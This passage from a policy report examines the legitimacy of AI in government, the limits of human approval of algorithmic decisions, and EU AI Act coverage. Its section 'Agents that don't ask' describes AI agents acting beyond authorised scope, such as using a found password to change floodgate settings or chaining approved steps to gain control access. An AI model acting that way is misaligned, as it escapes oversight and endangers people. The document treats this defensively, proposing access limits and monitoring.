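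Caputo reports no agency that has tried this whole arrangement, and he identifies several ways it could fail. An agency could design its public chatbot to stress a rule's benefits and play down its drawbacks. A model's explanation might cite factors that had no effect on its answer. The plan also depends on auditing work growing more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Overseers may keep up if a system ten times as complex takes only three times the work to audit, but Caputo accepts that if it takes ten times the work, his dossier would be one more layer of paperwork.

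Even he would not let AI settle everything. He considers it most useful for applying fixed criteria to large numbers of cases, and thinks it can help with the evidence behind technical rules. But a choice such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions needs democratic authority, which no technical system can supply. He calls passing off such a choice as a calculation "values laundering". Yet technical decisions are full of such choices, such as what value a reservoir program should put on a flooded home.

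### Being right and having the right

Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, argues that algorithms threaten the legitimacy of public decisions. He based the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's worry about "epistocracy", or rule by the people who know most. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A legitimate public decision must leave people real opportunities to take part.
2. Relying on algorithms limits those opportunities.
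3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher set aside the more familiar concerns about privacy and data protection, so better privacy law would not resolve the problem he raised. He considered both resisting the algorithms and accommodating them, but doubted that either would succeed without endangering other things people value.

The second premise is partly a factual claim, and it won't be true everywhere. If a town votes on its flood-warning threshold and has software apply it, residents may have more say than if a duty officer relied on instinct. Supporters of delegation may also reject the first premise or want it narrowed. Hardly anybody takes part in setting safety rules for aircraft parts, and few passengers think this makes the rules illegitimate.

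Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, focus on who is entitled to decide. They separate that from how a decision-maker uses power and what goals it serves. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whoever makes decisions that affect other people's interests has power over them.
2. Among free and equal people, such power is legitimate only if something reconciles it with their freedom and equality.
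3. Accuracy, expertise, efficiency and fairness are about how well somebody uses power, and don't explain why that person should have it.
4. A system's good record therefore can't make its decisions legitimate.

They give the example of a friend who is careless with money. Even if you care about her and would invest her money far better than she does, you aren't entitled to take over her bank account.

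Philosophers disagree about the third step. As Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge, some hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. The example of the friend is also less decisive than it looks, because her money is her own business, while a reservoir has to release some amount of water and somebody has to choose how much. But the example does show that being better at a decision is not always enough for legitimacy.

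Good results still matter on their view. Apartheid South Africa's government was illegitimate, yet it was right to enforce the law against murder. Similarly, residents should leave their homes when an unauthorised program correctly predicts a flood, and once they are safe, they can object to how the program got its role.

### What could make it legitimate?

Consent is the most familiar way to give somebody power over your affairs, but it must be informed and voluntary. Most people can't understand a complex model well enough to give informed consent, and people who live below a dam run by AI can't consent voluntarily if they have no alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so a system based on consent would be least legitimate for them. They think consent can work mainly where the stakes are low.

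Another possibility comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that the essentials of a constitution must rest on reasons that no reasonable person would reject. This standard works best for broad principles, such as equal political rights. It helps much less with the details of a public system, such as how many false flood alarms to accept for each correct warning, because reasonable people will disagree about them.

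Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which people have equal influence over who gets power and on what terms. This doesn't require voters to inspect code. A parliament lets insurance companies set premiums within limits, such as capital requirements and laws against discrimination, without voting on individual ones. It could similarly authorise an AI system and leave the technical choices to experts. On this account, a delegated decision can be legitimate because of how it was authorised, rather than because the software is accurate.

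A legislature can authorise the use of AI too vaguely to limit the power it delegates. For example, a law requiring a water agency to "use the best available technology" would let the agency or its supplier decide how much weight the software gives to a flooded home.

It can also be hard to tell when a government needs new authority to automate a decision. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an existing legitimate power doesn't need approving again, so a county that is allowed to choose housing sites doesn't need a new law to use a spreadsheet. But they think the power needs new authority if automation gives a new party influence over the decision or substantially changes how it is made. In RAND's housing scenario, an outside company that set the weights would be a new party. If county staff set the weights and the software only did the arithmetic, the case for a new law would be much weaker.

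### Machen and Pearce on climate policy

Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, accept that AI could make climate policy more efficient, but they worry it will narrow the options, reduce the range of people who influence decisions, and scatter responsibility.

AI can exclude some options from a decision because it needs machine-readable data. Farming software can optimise crop yields and carbon, but farmers' inherited knowledge of the land, which may protect the wider ecosystem, is hard to quantify and easy to dismiss. How a program weighs different goals is a political choice, but the public can't debate that choice if the weights are hidden. New systems may also inherit the faults of old ones. Integrated assessment models, which combine climate and economic calculations, already influence decisions about which places to protect or abandon.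 Critics have accused them of bias, including uneven treatment of flood risk by race and vulnerability. Generative AI also learns from past data, so it tends to favour existing arrangements.

These worries rest on a view of politics that Machen and Pearce take from the theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy needs a continuing struggle between opponents who accept each other as legitimate. A dispute over whether to build a sea wall for a village or pay its residents to move is about what people value, so using a program to determine the optimal policy cuts the dispute short.

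Machen and Pearce say economic climate models have shifted influence from ecologists and atmospheric physicists to modellers and statisticians. They expect AI to shift it further, towards software engineers and private companies in the United States and China. A chatbot that answers questions about the UN climate panel's reports may help more people understand them, but it doesn't give those people a share in climate decisions.

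AI can make conduct such as illegal logging easier to detect, but the same surveillance can be used against Indigenous communities. Detection improves accountability only where institutions are strong enough to act. Machine learning can forecast conflicts over water 12 months ahead. Machen and Pearce fear that such forecasts will direct attention to managing conflict in the places identified and away from whoever caused the shortage. That could weaken the principle that the polluter pays. When a system goes wrong, so many people and programs are involved that it is hard to hold anyone responsible.

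The paper argues its case without new data, so it can't show how often these harms occur. Some of them can also occur without AI, since officials gave ministers narrow shortlists long before they had computers. Software can also widen the choice, as Ningbo's faster flood simulations may do for its reservoir operators. Researchers could test whether AI narrows the options by giving an AI system to some planning teams but not others, then counting the different policies and kinds of evidence in their plans.

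### An emergency that never ends

Machen and Pearce's most original claim is that AI could bring emergency government into ordinary administration, with no time limit and no clear office-holder. In a traditional state of emergency, a known leader or body takes extra powers for a limited time. Many governments have declared a climate emergency, and some scholars fear that this will let them bypass democracy. Machen and Pearce argue that talk of a climate emergency would make the AI systems seem justified, and that the systems would deliver existing policies faster without opening up alternatives.

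If a governor responds to a drought by signing an order that cuts farmers' water by 20% for 60 days, farmers know whom to blame, and the legislature can refuse to extend the order. Suppose the water agency instead installs software that adjusts each farm's allocation every week according to drought risk. Three years later, some farms get 20% less water than before, although nobody declared an emergency. If a farmer complains, the agency may say that the software set the figure, while the supplier may say that the agency chose the settings.

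This is a plausible danger, but Machen and Pearce don't document a government where it has happened. The contrast with declared emergencies also shouldn't be overstated, because legislators can keep renewing emergency powers for years. Knowing who is responsible doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop them either. Australians knew which ministers ran Robodebt, and it still lasted more than four years.

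Machen and Pearce propose four principles for a limited use of AI:

1. Develop AI for particular fields and treat it as one source of knowledge among many.
2. Put its findings through strong political debate among experts and the public, and make room for legitimate disagreement in AI ethics.
3. Let experts and lay people deliberate within AI decision-making, including about the values that designers build in.
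4. Value knowledge that is hard to quantify and that data-driven analysis may exclude.

These are sensible but broad. They don't settle who has the final say when farmers disagree with the model's recommendation. They also omit a time limit and a named office-holder, the two safeguards that Machen and Pearce think routine AI government would lack. A legislature could add both by making the drought software's authority expire after two years unless legislators vote to renew it, and by naming the official who must defend each season's allocations.

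### What about central banks?

In a 2023 article that Machen and Pearce cite, Mark Coeckelbergh and Henrik Sætra describe a "technocracy-democracy dilemma" over AI and climate change, where technocracy means government by experts. In its simplest form, experts might act in time but without the public's agreement, while the public might not agree until it is too late. Machen and Pearce take from them the idea that society is at a critical juncture and can still influence where AI leads.

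Democracies already tolerate some technocracy. Central bankers are unelected and use models that few voters understand, and their decisions affect mortgages and jobs. If opacity and limited participation are enough to make AI illegitimate, central banks seem illegitimate too. Some critics would accept that conclusion. Anyone who wants to keep central banks but reject AI has to find a relevant difference between them.

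One difference is that central banks usually have a narrow goal, such as stable prices, which elected politicians set and can change. Another is that a governor is a named person with a term of office who has to explain decisions to a parliament. The European Central Bank is a harder case, because every member state would have to agree to amend a treaty before its main goal could change. If its decisions are legitimate, fairly distant authorisation must be enough.

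The position of expert agencies is also less settled than it was. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended Congress's 90-year-old power to protect the heads of such agencies from removal by the president. Caputo reads this and related rulings as attempts to give power to institutions that the public can understand and hold responsible. He objects that technical questions stay just as technical when courts or Congress take them over.

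These comparisons suggest that opacity alone is a weak reason to call AI illegitimate. A legislature could let an agency use AI on much the same terms it sets for a central bank, with a narrow goal, a named head and the option to withdraw permission. But those terms are harder to maintain with software. A supplier can replace a model overnight, while nobody can replace a central bank governor that quickly. Journalists and legislators can spend days debating one interest-rate decision, but they can't give the same scrutiny to each piece of advice from Ningbo's model, which issues new advice every five minutes.

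Climate adaptation also has no single agreed goal comparable to a central bank's goal of stable prices. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no established science tells a society which goal to optimise. A parliament that wanted to treat a climate AI system like a central bank would first have to agree on the system's purpose.

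### Better by whose measure?

Suppose a city can afford only one of two plans for hot summers. Plan A would save 100 people who could each expect to live another 8 years. Plan B would save 40 people who could each expect another 50. Plan A saves more lives, but plan B saves more years of life:

$$100 \times 8 = 800, \qquad 40 \times 50 = 2{,}000$$

Even a perfect forecast would not settle which plan is better. If the software counts years and picks plan B, its supporters can't defend the choice by saying that AI gets better results, because people disagree about what counts as a better result. Good results therefore can't replace consent here. The city first needs a fair way to choose the measure, such as a vote, which the losing side may accept because it had an equal say.

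Good results are a much stronger argument for using an AI system when people with different priorities would all prefer them. If a new flood model misses fewer floods, raises fewer false alarms and costs less, residents can all prefer it even if they disagree about how to weigh those things. Stone and Mittelstadt would still want somebody with proper authority to adopt the model, but it would be strange for a council to refuse. Most real systems involve trade-offs, though, and an average can hide them. A model that improves flood warnings on average across a region may make them worse for one valley.

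Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that elected governments also fall short of equal influence. Rich donors have more sway than tenants, and people not yet born cannot vote on the sea walls they will depend on. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that no democracy fully meets their ideal and treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so it would be unfair to compare AI with a perfect parliament. But if lobbyists already have too much influence over a legislature, letting a supplier choose the weights is unlikely to help tenants.

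### Public acceptance

Social scientists often follow the sociologist Max Weber in using "legitimacy" to mean that people believe power is rightful. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word this way and argues that a safe and useful system can still lack legitimacy. Social media companies, for example, made it far easier to publish and organise, yet many people came to question why a few firms should set the rules for public speech.

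A survey experiment can measure such beliefs. Researchers might describe the same water-rationing decision to 900 people, telling 300 that officials made it, 300 that AI made it, and 300 that officials made it with AI's advice. Because the researchers assign these versions at random, a clear difference in the average ratings would show how much the decision-maker's identity mattered. They should also vary whether the decision helps or hurts the respondent, since people may like an algorithm better when it gives them more water.

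Even a perfect survey of this kind wouldn't establish that the decision was legitimate in Stone and Mittelstadt's sense. Abiri describes research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) on the effect of legal form without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Respondents saw a policy as more legitimate when it was put into legal form, even when it censored online speech. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. The research concerned law rather than AI, but a government could use the same methods to win acceptance for an algorithm. Official-looking rules and a polite explanation might make the algorithm seem more legitimate without giving anyone more control over it.

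People can also approve of a system because they don't know what it does. Stone and Mittelstadt note that Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct became public. They expect misplaced approval to be especially likely with automated systems, which often seem objective, are frequently secret and become harder to question as people get used to them. For example, residents may be content with a flood model that led to a wall being built in the wrong place, because no flood has yet exposed the error.

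Public acceptance still matters, because an evacuation order achieves little if people ignore it. Abiri recommends that institutions people already recognise make the rules for AI, explain them in familiar terms and give people a real chance to challenge decisions. A council that did this before flood season might get more residents to leave when the warning came. It would also have to be ready to change the system if residents' challenges proved right.

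## Does requiring a human to approve decisions work?

Requiring a human to approve decisions works only if that person notices when the software is wrong and can correct it. Governments often answer worries about delegation by promising that a person will make the final decision, which seems to keep authority with somebody the public can question. But an engineer who has to sign the order before a floodgate opens may have two minutes to decide, no information beyond what is on her screen, and a manager who counts how many orders she clears.

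Two opposite habits make human approval less effective. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It includes failing to act because no alert came, as when a duty officer ignores a phone call about a rising river because her screen shows no warning. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. Correcting one habit can make the other worse, because an official who learns to trust the software less may reject its good advice along with the bad.

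### Green's two criticisms

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict only decisions that software makes entirely by itself, and an agency can get around these by having somebody click "approve". Others require that an official be free to overrule the software. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight. None of the documents defines that term, but it usually means that the official can overrule the software, understands it and weighs other information too.

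Green first argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green thinks the task is badly designed, because an agency buys software that it believes predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot the software's mistakes.

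This argument is weaker where the reviewer has information that the software lacks. An engineer who forecasts floods less accurately than the model can still correct its forecast if she knows that a log hit the river gauge this morning.

His second criticism is that oversight rules protect the people who chose the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers for a poor investigation, and the detective and the commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not decided to use the system, so in Bovens's terms the forum was questioning the wrong actor.

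An oversight rule can also contradict itself. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if they kept their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

Most of Green's evidence comes from risk scores and facial recognition, and all of it is older than today's language models.

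### What reviewers do with advice

Automation bias is less universal than Green's examples suggest. In research published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and found no evidence of automation bias. They again found none in a second experiment, but participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made it. They call this selective adherence. It did not appear when they repeated the experiment with civil servants.

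*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets don't seem to have been more willing to accept correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

Reviewers may also fail to notice unfairness. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some were advised by a fair AI and others by a discriminatory one, and the two groups were equally likely to follow the advice. An early account by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that participants largely ignored it. The fair AI still reduced gender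 bias, though it did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025). An agency worried about discrimination would do better to fix the software than to rely on reviewers to correct its advice.

### Two trials with language models

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a suggested answer to every question. The suggestions looked like a chatbot's, but the researchers had written them in advance to control how many were wrong.

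| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

This is good evidence that people can do better with AI than without it, since even the worst suggestions helped on average. But when the suggestions were at least 80% accurate, caseworkers would have scored higher by accepting every one. They rejected many correct suggestions on hard questions, where caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct still got only 65% right, compared with 22% in the control group. They also followed wrong suggestions on easy questions they could often have answered themselves, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds.

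The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so the trial shows how well people can judge advice without independent information. At work, they could check the policy manual. They also advise applicants rather than approve claims.

Real systems often get this kind of question wrong. The custom chatbot that inspired the trial answered 85% of its questions correctly. Claude Opus 5, the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, scored 76.93% on that separate test of 459 questions about food benefits. Staff also may not keep using such a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

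In a trial reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) found no benefit in quality or speed when Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims used a language model. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official has to send them further questions. The model suggested topics and drafted questions, which officials could edit. Officials worked on real past claims, some with the model and others without, and the agency's quality reviewers judged the results.

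Officials rated the system highly, and its results were much better than those in the historical records. But officials working without it in the trial also did just as well, perhaps because people work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and the AI saved no time. If Colorado had compared the AI only with its historical records, it would probably have declared the system a success. The AI may have reduced the differences between officials, which would help claimants whose results depend on which official handles their case.

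People also sometimes do better than the software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Another study found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. A model got better at predicting those judges' decisions when researchers gave it additional information, which suggests that the judges were using something relevant that the tool had missed. Green cites an evaluation which found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the screening tool's errors.

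### When review adds mistakes

Suppose a water utility's software recommends leaving 10,000 pipe joints alone for another year, and 200 of those recommendations are wrong. Reviewers check them all. They catch 80 of the wrong recommendations and approve 99% of the 9,800 correct ones, but they reverse the other 98 and order unnecessary repairs. The 120 errors they missed and the 98 they introduced add up to 218, compared with 200 if the utility had accepted every recommendation.

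Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of sound recommendations that they wrongly reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only when

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,f, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

When 2% of recommendations are wrong, the right-hand side is 49, so reviewers have to be more than 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a sound one. Here they are only 40 times as likely. To pass the threshold, they would have to catch more than 49% of the wrong recommendations while still reversing 1% of the sound ones, or reverse fewer than about 0.8% of the sound ones while still catching 40% of the wrong ones.

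| Wrong before review | Wrong ones caught | Sound ones reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 1% | 218 |
| 200 | 60% | 1% | 178 |
| 200 | 40% | 0.5% | 169 |
| 500 | 40% | 1% | 395 |
| 100 | 40% | 1% | 159 |

The same reviewers are useful when the software makes 500 mistakes and harmful when it makes 100. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes once the software's error rate falls below about 2.4%. An agency could therefore introduce human approval when it helps, improve the software every year, and end up with a rule that adds errors. By the same calculation, review is clearly worth having for a chatbot that gets 23% of benefit questions wrong, if the reviewers are about this good.

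However, counting errors equally is a choice, and a burst main usually does more damage than an unnecessary repair. If a burst is more than about 1.2 times as bad, the 80 bursts avoided outweigh the 98 unnecessary repairs, and the review is worthwhile after all. Somebody has to decide how much worse a burst is, just as somebody has to decide how much stored water a flooded home is worth.

Review also takes time. At five minutes a joint, checking all 10,000 takes 833 hours, more than ten hours for each error caught. The utility could instead check only the 1,000 joints with the software's lowest confidence scores. If those include 150 of the 200 errors, reviewers with the same rates would catch 60 and wrongly reverse about 8 correct decisions, leaving about 148 errors. In the same total time, they could spend ten times as long on each joint, which might improve both rates. This works only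 if errors tend to be concentrated among the joints with low scores, so the utility should also check a random sample of the rest.

### What reviewers need

Having too little time affects how people think as well as how much they can read. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance on software. An official who has to clear 300 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, which leaves hardly any time to consult a second document.

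A reviewer also needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the software, such as an inspector's photograph or a call to the site. The software's explanations are a poor substitute. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting, but cites research in which telling people how uncertain a model was helped them spot unreliable advice. If the agency has room for only one extra line on the screen, an accurate estimate of confidence, such as "60% sure", is probably more useful than a fluent explanation.

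Another idea is to have the official make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's advice. Green considers this promising, because the official can't simply adopt the machine's answer. But it could make her more stubborn. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), a study of officials who deal directly with the public, found that they trust AI recommendations that confirm their own professional judgement. An official who has already written down "refuse" may take a matching recommendation as proof that she was right, and dismiss a conflicting one as an error. An agency could address this by sending every case where the official and the AI disagree to a second person.

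*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reviewers should be able to override the system without harming their careers. Overrides take longer than approvals, so they can hurt staff whose managers judge them by the number of cases they process. This discourages overrides even if nobody intends it. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly, which reduces automation bias. This finding need not conflict with Green's complaint about scapegoats, because an agency can hold a reviewer responsible for checking the evidence and still hold its leaders responsible for buying a bad system.

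### Testing the reviewers

The utility needs to know its reviewers' rates to use the error calculation. It could estimate how many errors they catch by planting some, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends doing in training. If it adds 100 recommendations it knows are wrong to the normal queue and reviewers catch 40, their true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. Somebody has to withdraw the planted cases before a crew acts on them.

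The rate of false reversals is harder to measure. If reviewers reverse 1% of sound recommendations, a test with 100 sound cases will produce one reversal on average, too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5%. Distinguishing them would take thousands of cases, or a record of what crews found each time a reviewer ordered a repair.

Testing reviewers with planted errors also works only where there is a right answer, such as whether a joint leaks. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that reviewers under the EU's law must protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. Whether a hiring decision was fair depends on law and context, so it may be impossible to be certain that a reviewer judged it wrongly.

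Publishing how often officials overrule the software would help outsiders, but the figure is easy to misread. The utility's reviewers overrule 178 of 10,000 recommendations, or 1.8%. That looks healthy because 2% of the recommendations are wrong, but more than half of the reversals are mistakes. Some official guidance treats too much agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it. A manager who responded by setting a target for overrides could easily get more mistaken overrides. The agency should publish what happened after each override where it can. It should also compare override rates for different groups, since Green wants agencies to check overrides for racial disparities.

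Staff need practice without the software too, so the utility could give its inspectors a batch of joints every month with the recommendations hidden. This would also show how well they do alone, which the utility needs to know to judge whether the software is helping.

Green accepts that better design may improve human oversight, but he reports that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He also argues that even a perfect reviewer can't fix a system that an agency should not be using, such as one whose purpose is unjust.

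### Limits before, audits after

Approving each decision is only one way to keep people in charge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall results.

Fast control needs the second or third arrangement. Officials have time to debate a limit in advance, such as the most water a dam's software may release on its own, and an auditor can later check whether the software stayed within the limit and whether the limit was right.

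An audit can also reveal a pattern that nobody would see while approving one decision at a time, such as software cutting the water pressure in poor districts twice as often as in rich ones. But because an audit comes after the harm, it is a reasonable safeguard for a traffic light that stays red too long and not for a release of water that could drown somebody. The limit on such a release has to be strict enough to prevent the worst outcome.

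For slower decisions, Green would match the arrangement to the task. If a decision needs little discretion and tests show that the software is reliable, he would let the software do most of the work, with some supervision. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable, he would leave it to people alone. For cases in between, an agency would have to show by experiment that the software improves its staff's decisions, and ideally test it on officials before using it. The Colorado trial shows that an agency can run such an experiment, and that the results may be disappointing. Green also wants each agency to justify its choice in a public report and wait for public approval before it starts. That would make leaders answer for the system, but public approval could become a formality too, and Green reports no agency that has tried his whole scheme.

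### Agents that don't ask

In 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their operators had authorised. Requiring an official's approval does not prevent this, because she can refuse only the actions that reach her. Suppose a city allows an agent to read reservoir levels and draft release orders for an engineer to sign. If the agent finds a stored password and changes a gate setting directly, the engineer never gets an order to reject, and her record of approvals shows no sign of a problem.

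A human approver can miss what an agent is doing even when it submits every step to her. She might approve a request to copy a file, another to open a connection and a third to run a test, each harmless on its own, without seeing that together they give the agent access to the gates.

The city therefore has to limit what the agent can do. It can give the agent an account that can read the gauges but can't write to the controls, and keep passwords where the agent can't reach them. It also needs a log the agent can't edit, and someone watching the log who can cut off the agent's access at once.

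## What do laws and public watchdogs require today?

A city that tests its reviewers and keeps its AI agents away from the floodgates mostly does so by choice. Many governments now have rules on public-sector AI. Some rules only let people find out that a system exists. Others require an agency to examine the system before using it, let people challenge a decision, let an auditor check the results, or give someone the power to stop it. Disclosure is the most common requirement and the easiest to satisfy on paper.

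### Which systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some duties apply to providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and others to deployers, who use it. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

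| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting weather, floods or the monsoon | Not by itself |
| Detecting outbreaks or forecasting hospital admissions | Not by itself |
| Choosing which arriving travellers to test for a disease | Probably, because the list includes health risks posed by people entering the EU |
| Checking who is eligible for a public health service | Yes |
| Ranking emergency patients by urgency | Yes |
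| Keeping water pressure or road traffic safe | Yes, if the AI is a safety component |
| Cutting a pumping station's electricity bill | No, unless a failure would endanger people |

Greece's Eva would probably count as high-risk today, although its designers could argue that it rated countries rather than individual travellers. In health services, the European Commission considers cancer-screening software high-risk if it invites people and checks whether they are eligible, but not if it only identifies people who need preventive care and nobody uses its output to set priorities.

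The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six kinds of infrastructure on the list: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Trains and aircraft come mainly under their own safety laws.

The Act's high-risk list covers water supply but doesn't obviously cover flood protection. The same gate-control software might therefore be high-risk at a drinking-water reservoir and unlisted at a flood barrier. Weather models are also unlisted, even though errors in weather forecasts cause many errors in flood forecasts. So the Act may cover a program that opens a gate but not the forecast that led it to do so.

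A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, narrowed what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes software used only for efficiency, convenience or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The health and safety condition matters because the provider defines the software's intended purpose. A company could market a reservoir program as a way to save water, but it would still be a safety component if a fault could cause someone to drown.

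The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, and its examples could still change.

### Later deadlines

The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk duties. For uses on the list, they now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union said it postponed them mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule.

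A system already in service when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private operators have no such deadline. A privately owned water company that installs a safety system in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for decades without meeting the new duties. Suppliers may also keep selling new copies of the same model, provided its design doesn't change.

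National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause, and other parts of the Act do still apply. But the delay is long for a resident who wants to question a government's high-risk system.

### Knowing that a system exists

The AI Act sets up a public EU database of high-risk systems. Providers must register most systems listed in Annex III, and public authorities must register their use of them. Providers of infrastructure systems instead register them at national level, outside the public database. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section of the database, so a future system like Eva would probably be hidden from the public too.

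Some of this secrecy has security reasons, because a list of the safety software at every waterworks would help an attacker. But a government could publish the purpose of a reservoir program and the name of the official responsible for it without publishing the program's network address.

A provider can also decide that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must still register the system, but the Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the public entry, so outsiders can see that a company has claimed an exemption but not why. The provider must keep the full assessment, which authorities can request.

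Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies are supposed to publish what an algorithmic tool does, who owns it and how it affects decisions. In 2024 the government made the standard mandatory for central departments, by policy rather than law, with exemptions for sensitive matters such as national security. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which can embarrass departments into publishing more but can't fine them, reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had been published by that January.

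When the Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, government bodies had no general legal duty to use it. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and performance, reported that central government bodies had 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of them were in the register, so a system's absence from it was little evidence that the government didn't have that system.

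### Australia's transparency statements

Australia requires each federal agency to publish an AI transparency statement, rather than an entry for each system. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched agency websites in November 2025, more than a year after the policy came out. They found statements from 101 of 173 agencies (about 58%), excluding defence and intelligence bodies. They counted only pages with an appropriate title, so they may have missed a few.

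The statements were short, with a median of 498 words, but were typically written at a college reading level. All of them mentioned compliance with regulations, and 92% described some kind of monitoring. Only 74% discussed effects on the public, and 41% explained what the agency meant by AI. Pan and colleagues also used a language model to score the statements for plain language, and the average was 1.55 out of 4. That score is less reliable because a human checked only ten of the model's judgements.

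Agencies that deal with vulnerable people often stressed what they did not do. Services Australia, for example, promised that humans make the final decisions. But the statements generally left out how staff review the software's output or how often they overrule it, and without those details nobody can tell whether the human check works.

The definition of AI creates a larger gap. The Australian Taxation Office doesn't count analytics based on fixed rules as AI. Robodebt's income averaging was a fixed rule, so a revived Robodebt might never appear in an AI transparency statement. Pan and colleagues point out that an agency could also train a model on data, turn the result into fixed rules and leave those rules out of its statement, even though they would keep any bias in the data. The EU's definition has a similar limit because it covers only systems that infer how to produce their output.

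The study measured what the statements contained but didn't check them against the software in use, so an agency whose statement was complete and readable but false would have done well.

### Examining a system before use

An impact assessment makes an agency write down who could be harmed while it can still change its plans. The AI Act requires one from public bodies, and from private companies that provide public services, before they first use most high-risk systems on the list. The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out what it must contain:

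- how, when and how often the deployer will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The deployer must send the results to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the assessment if circumstances change.

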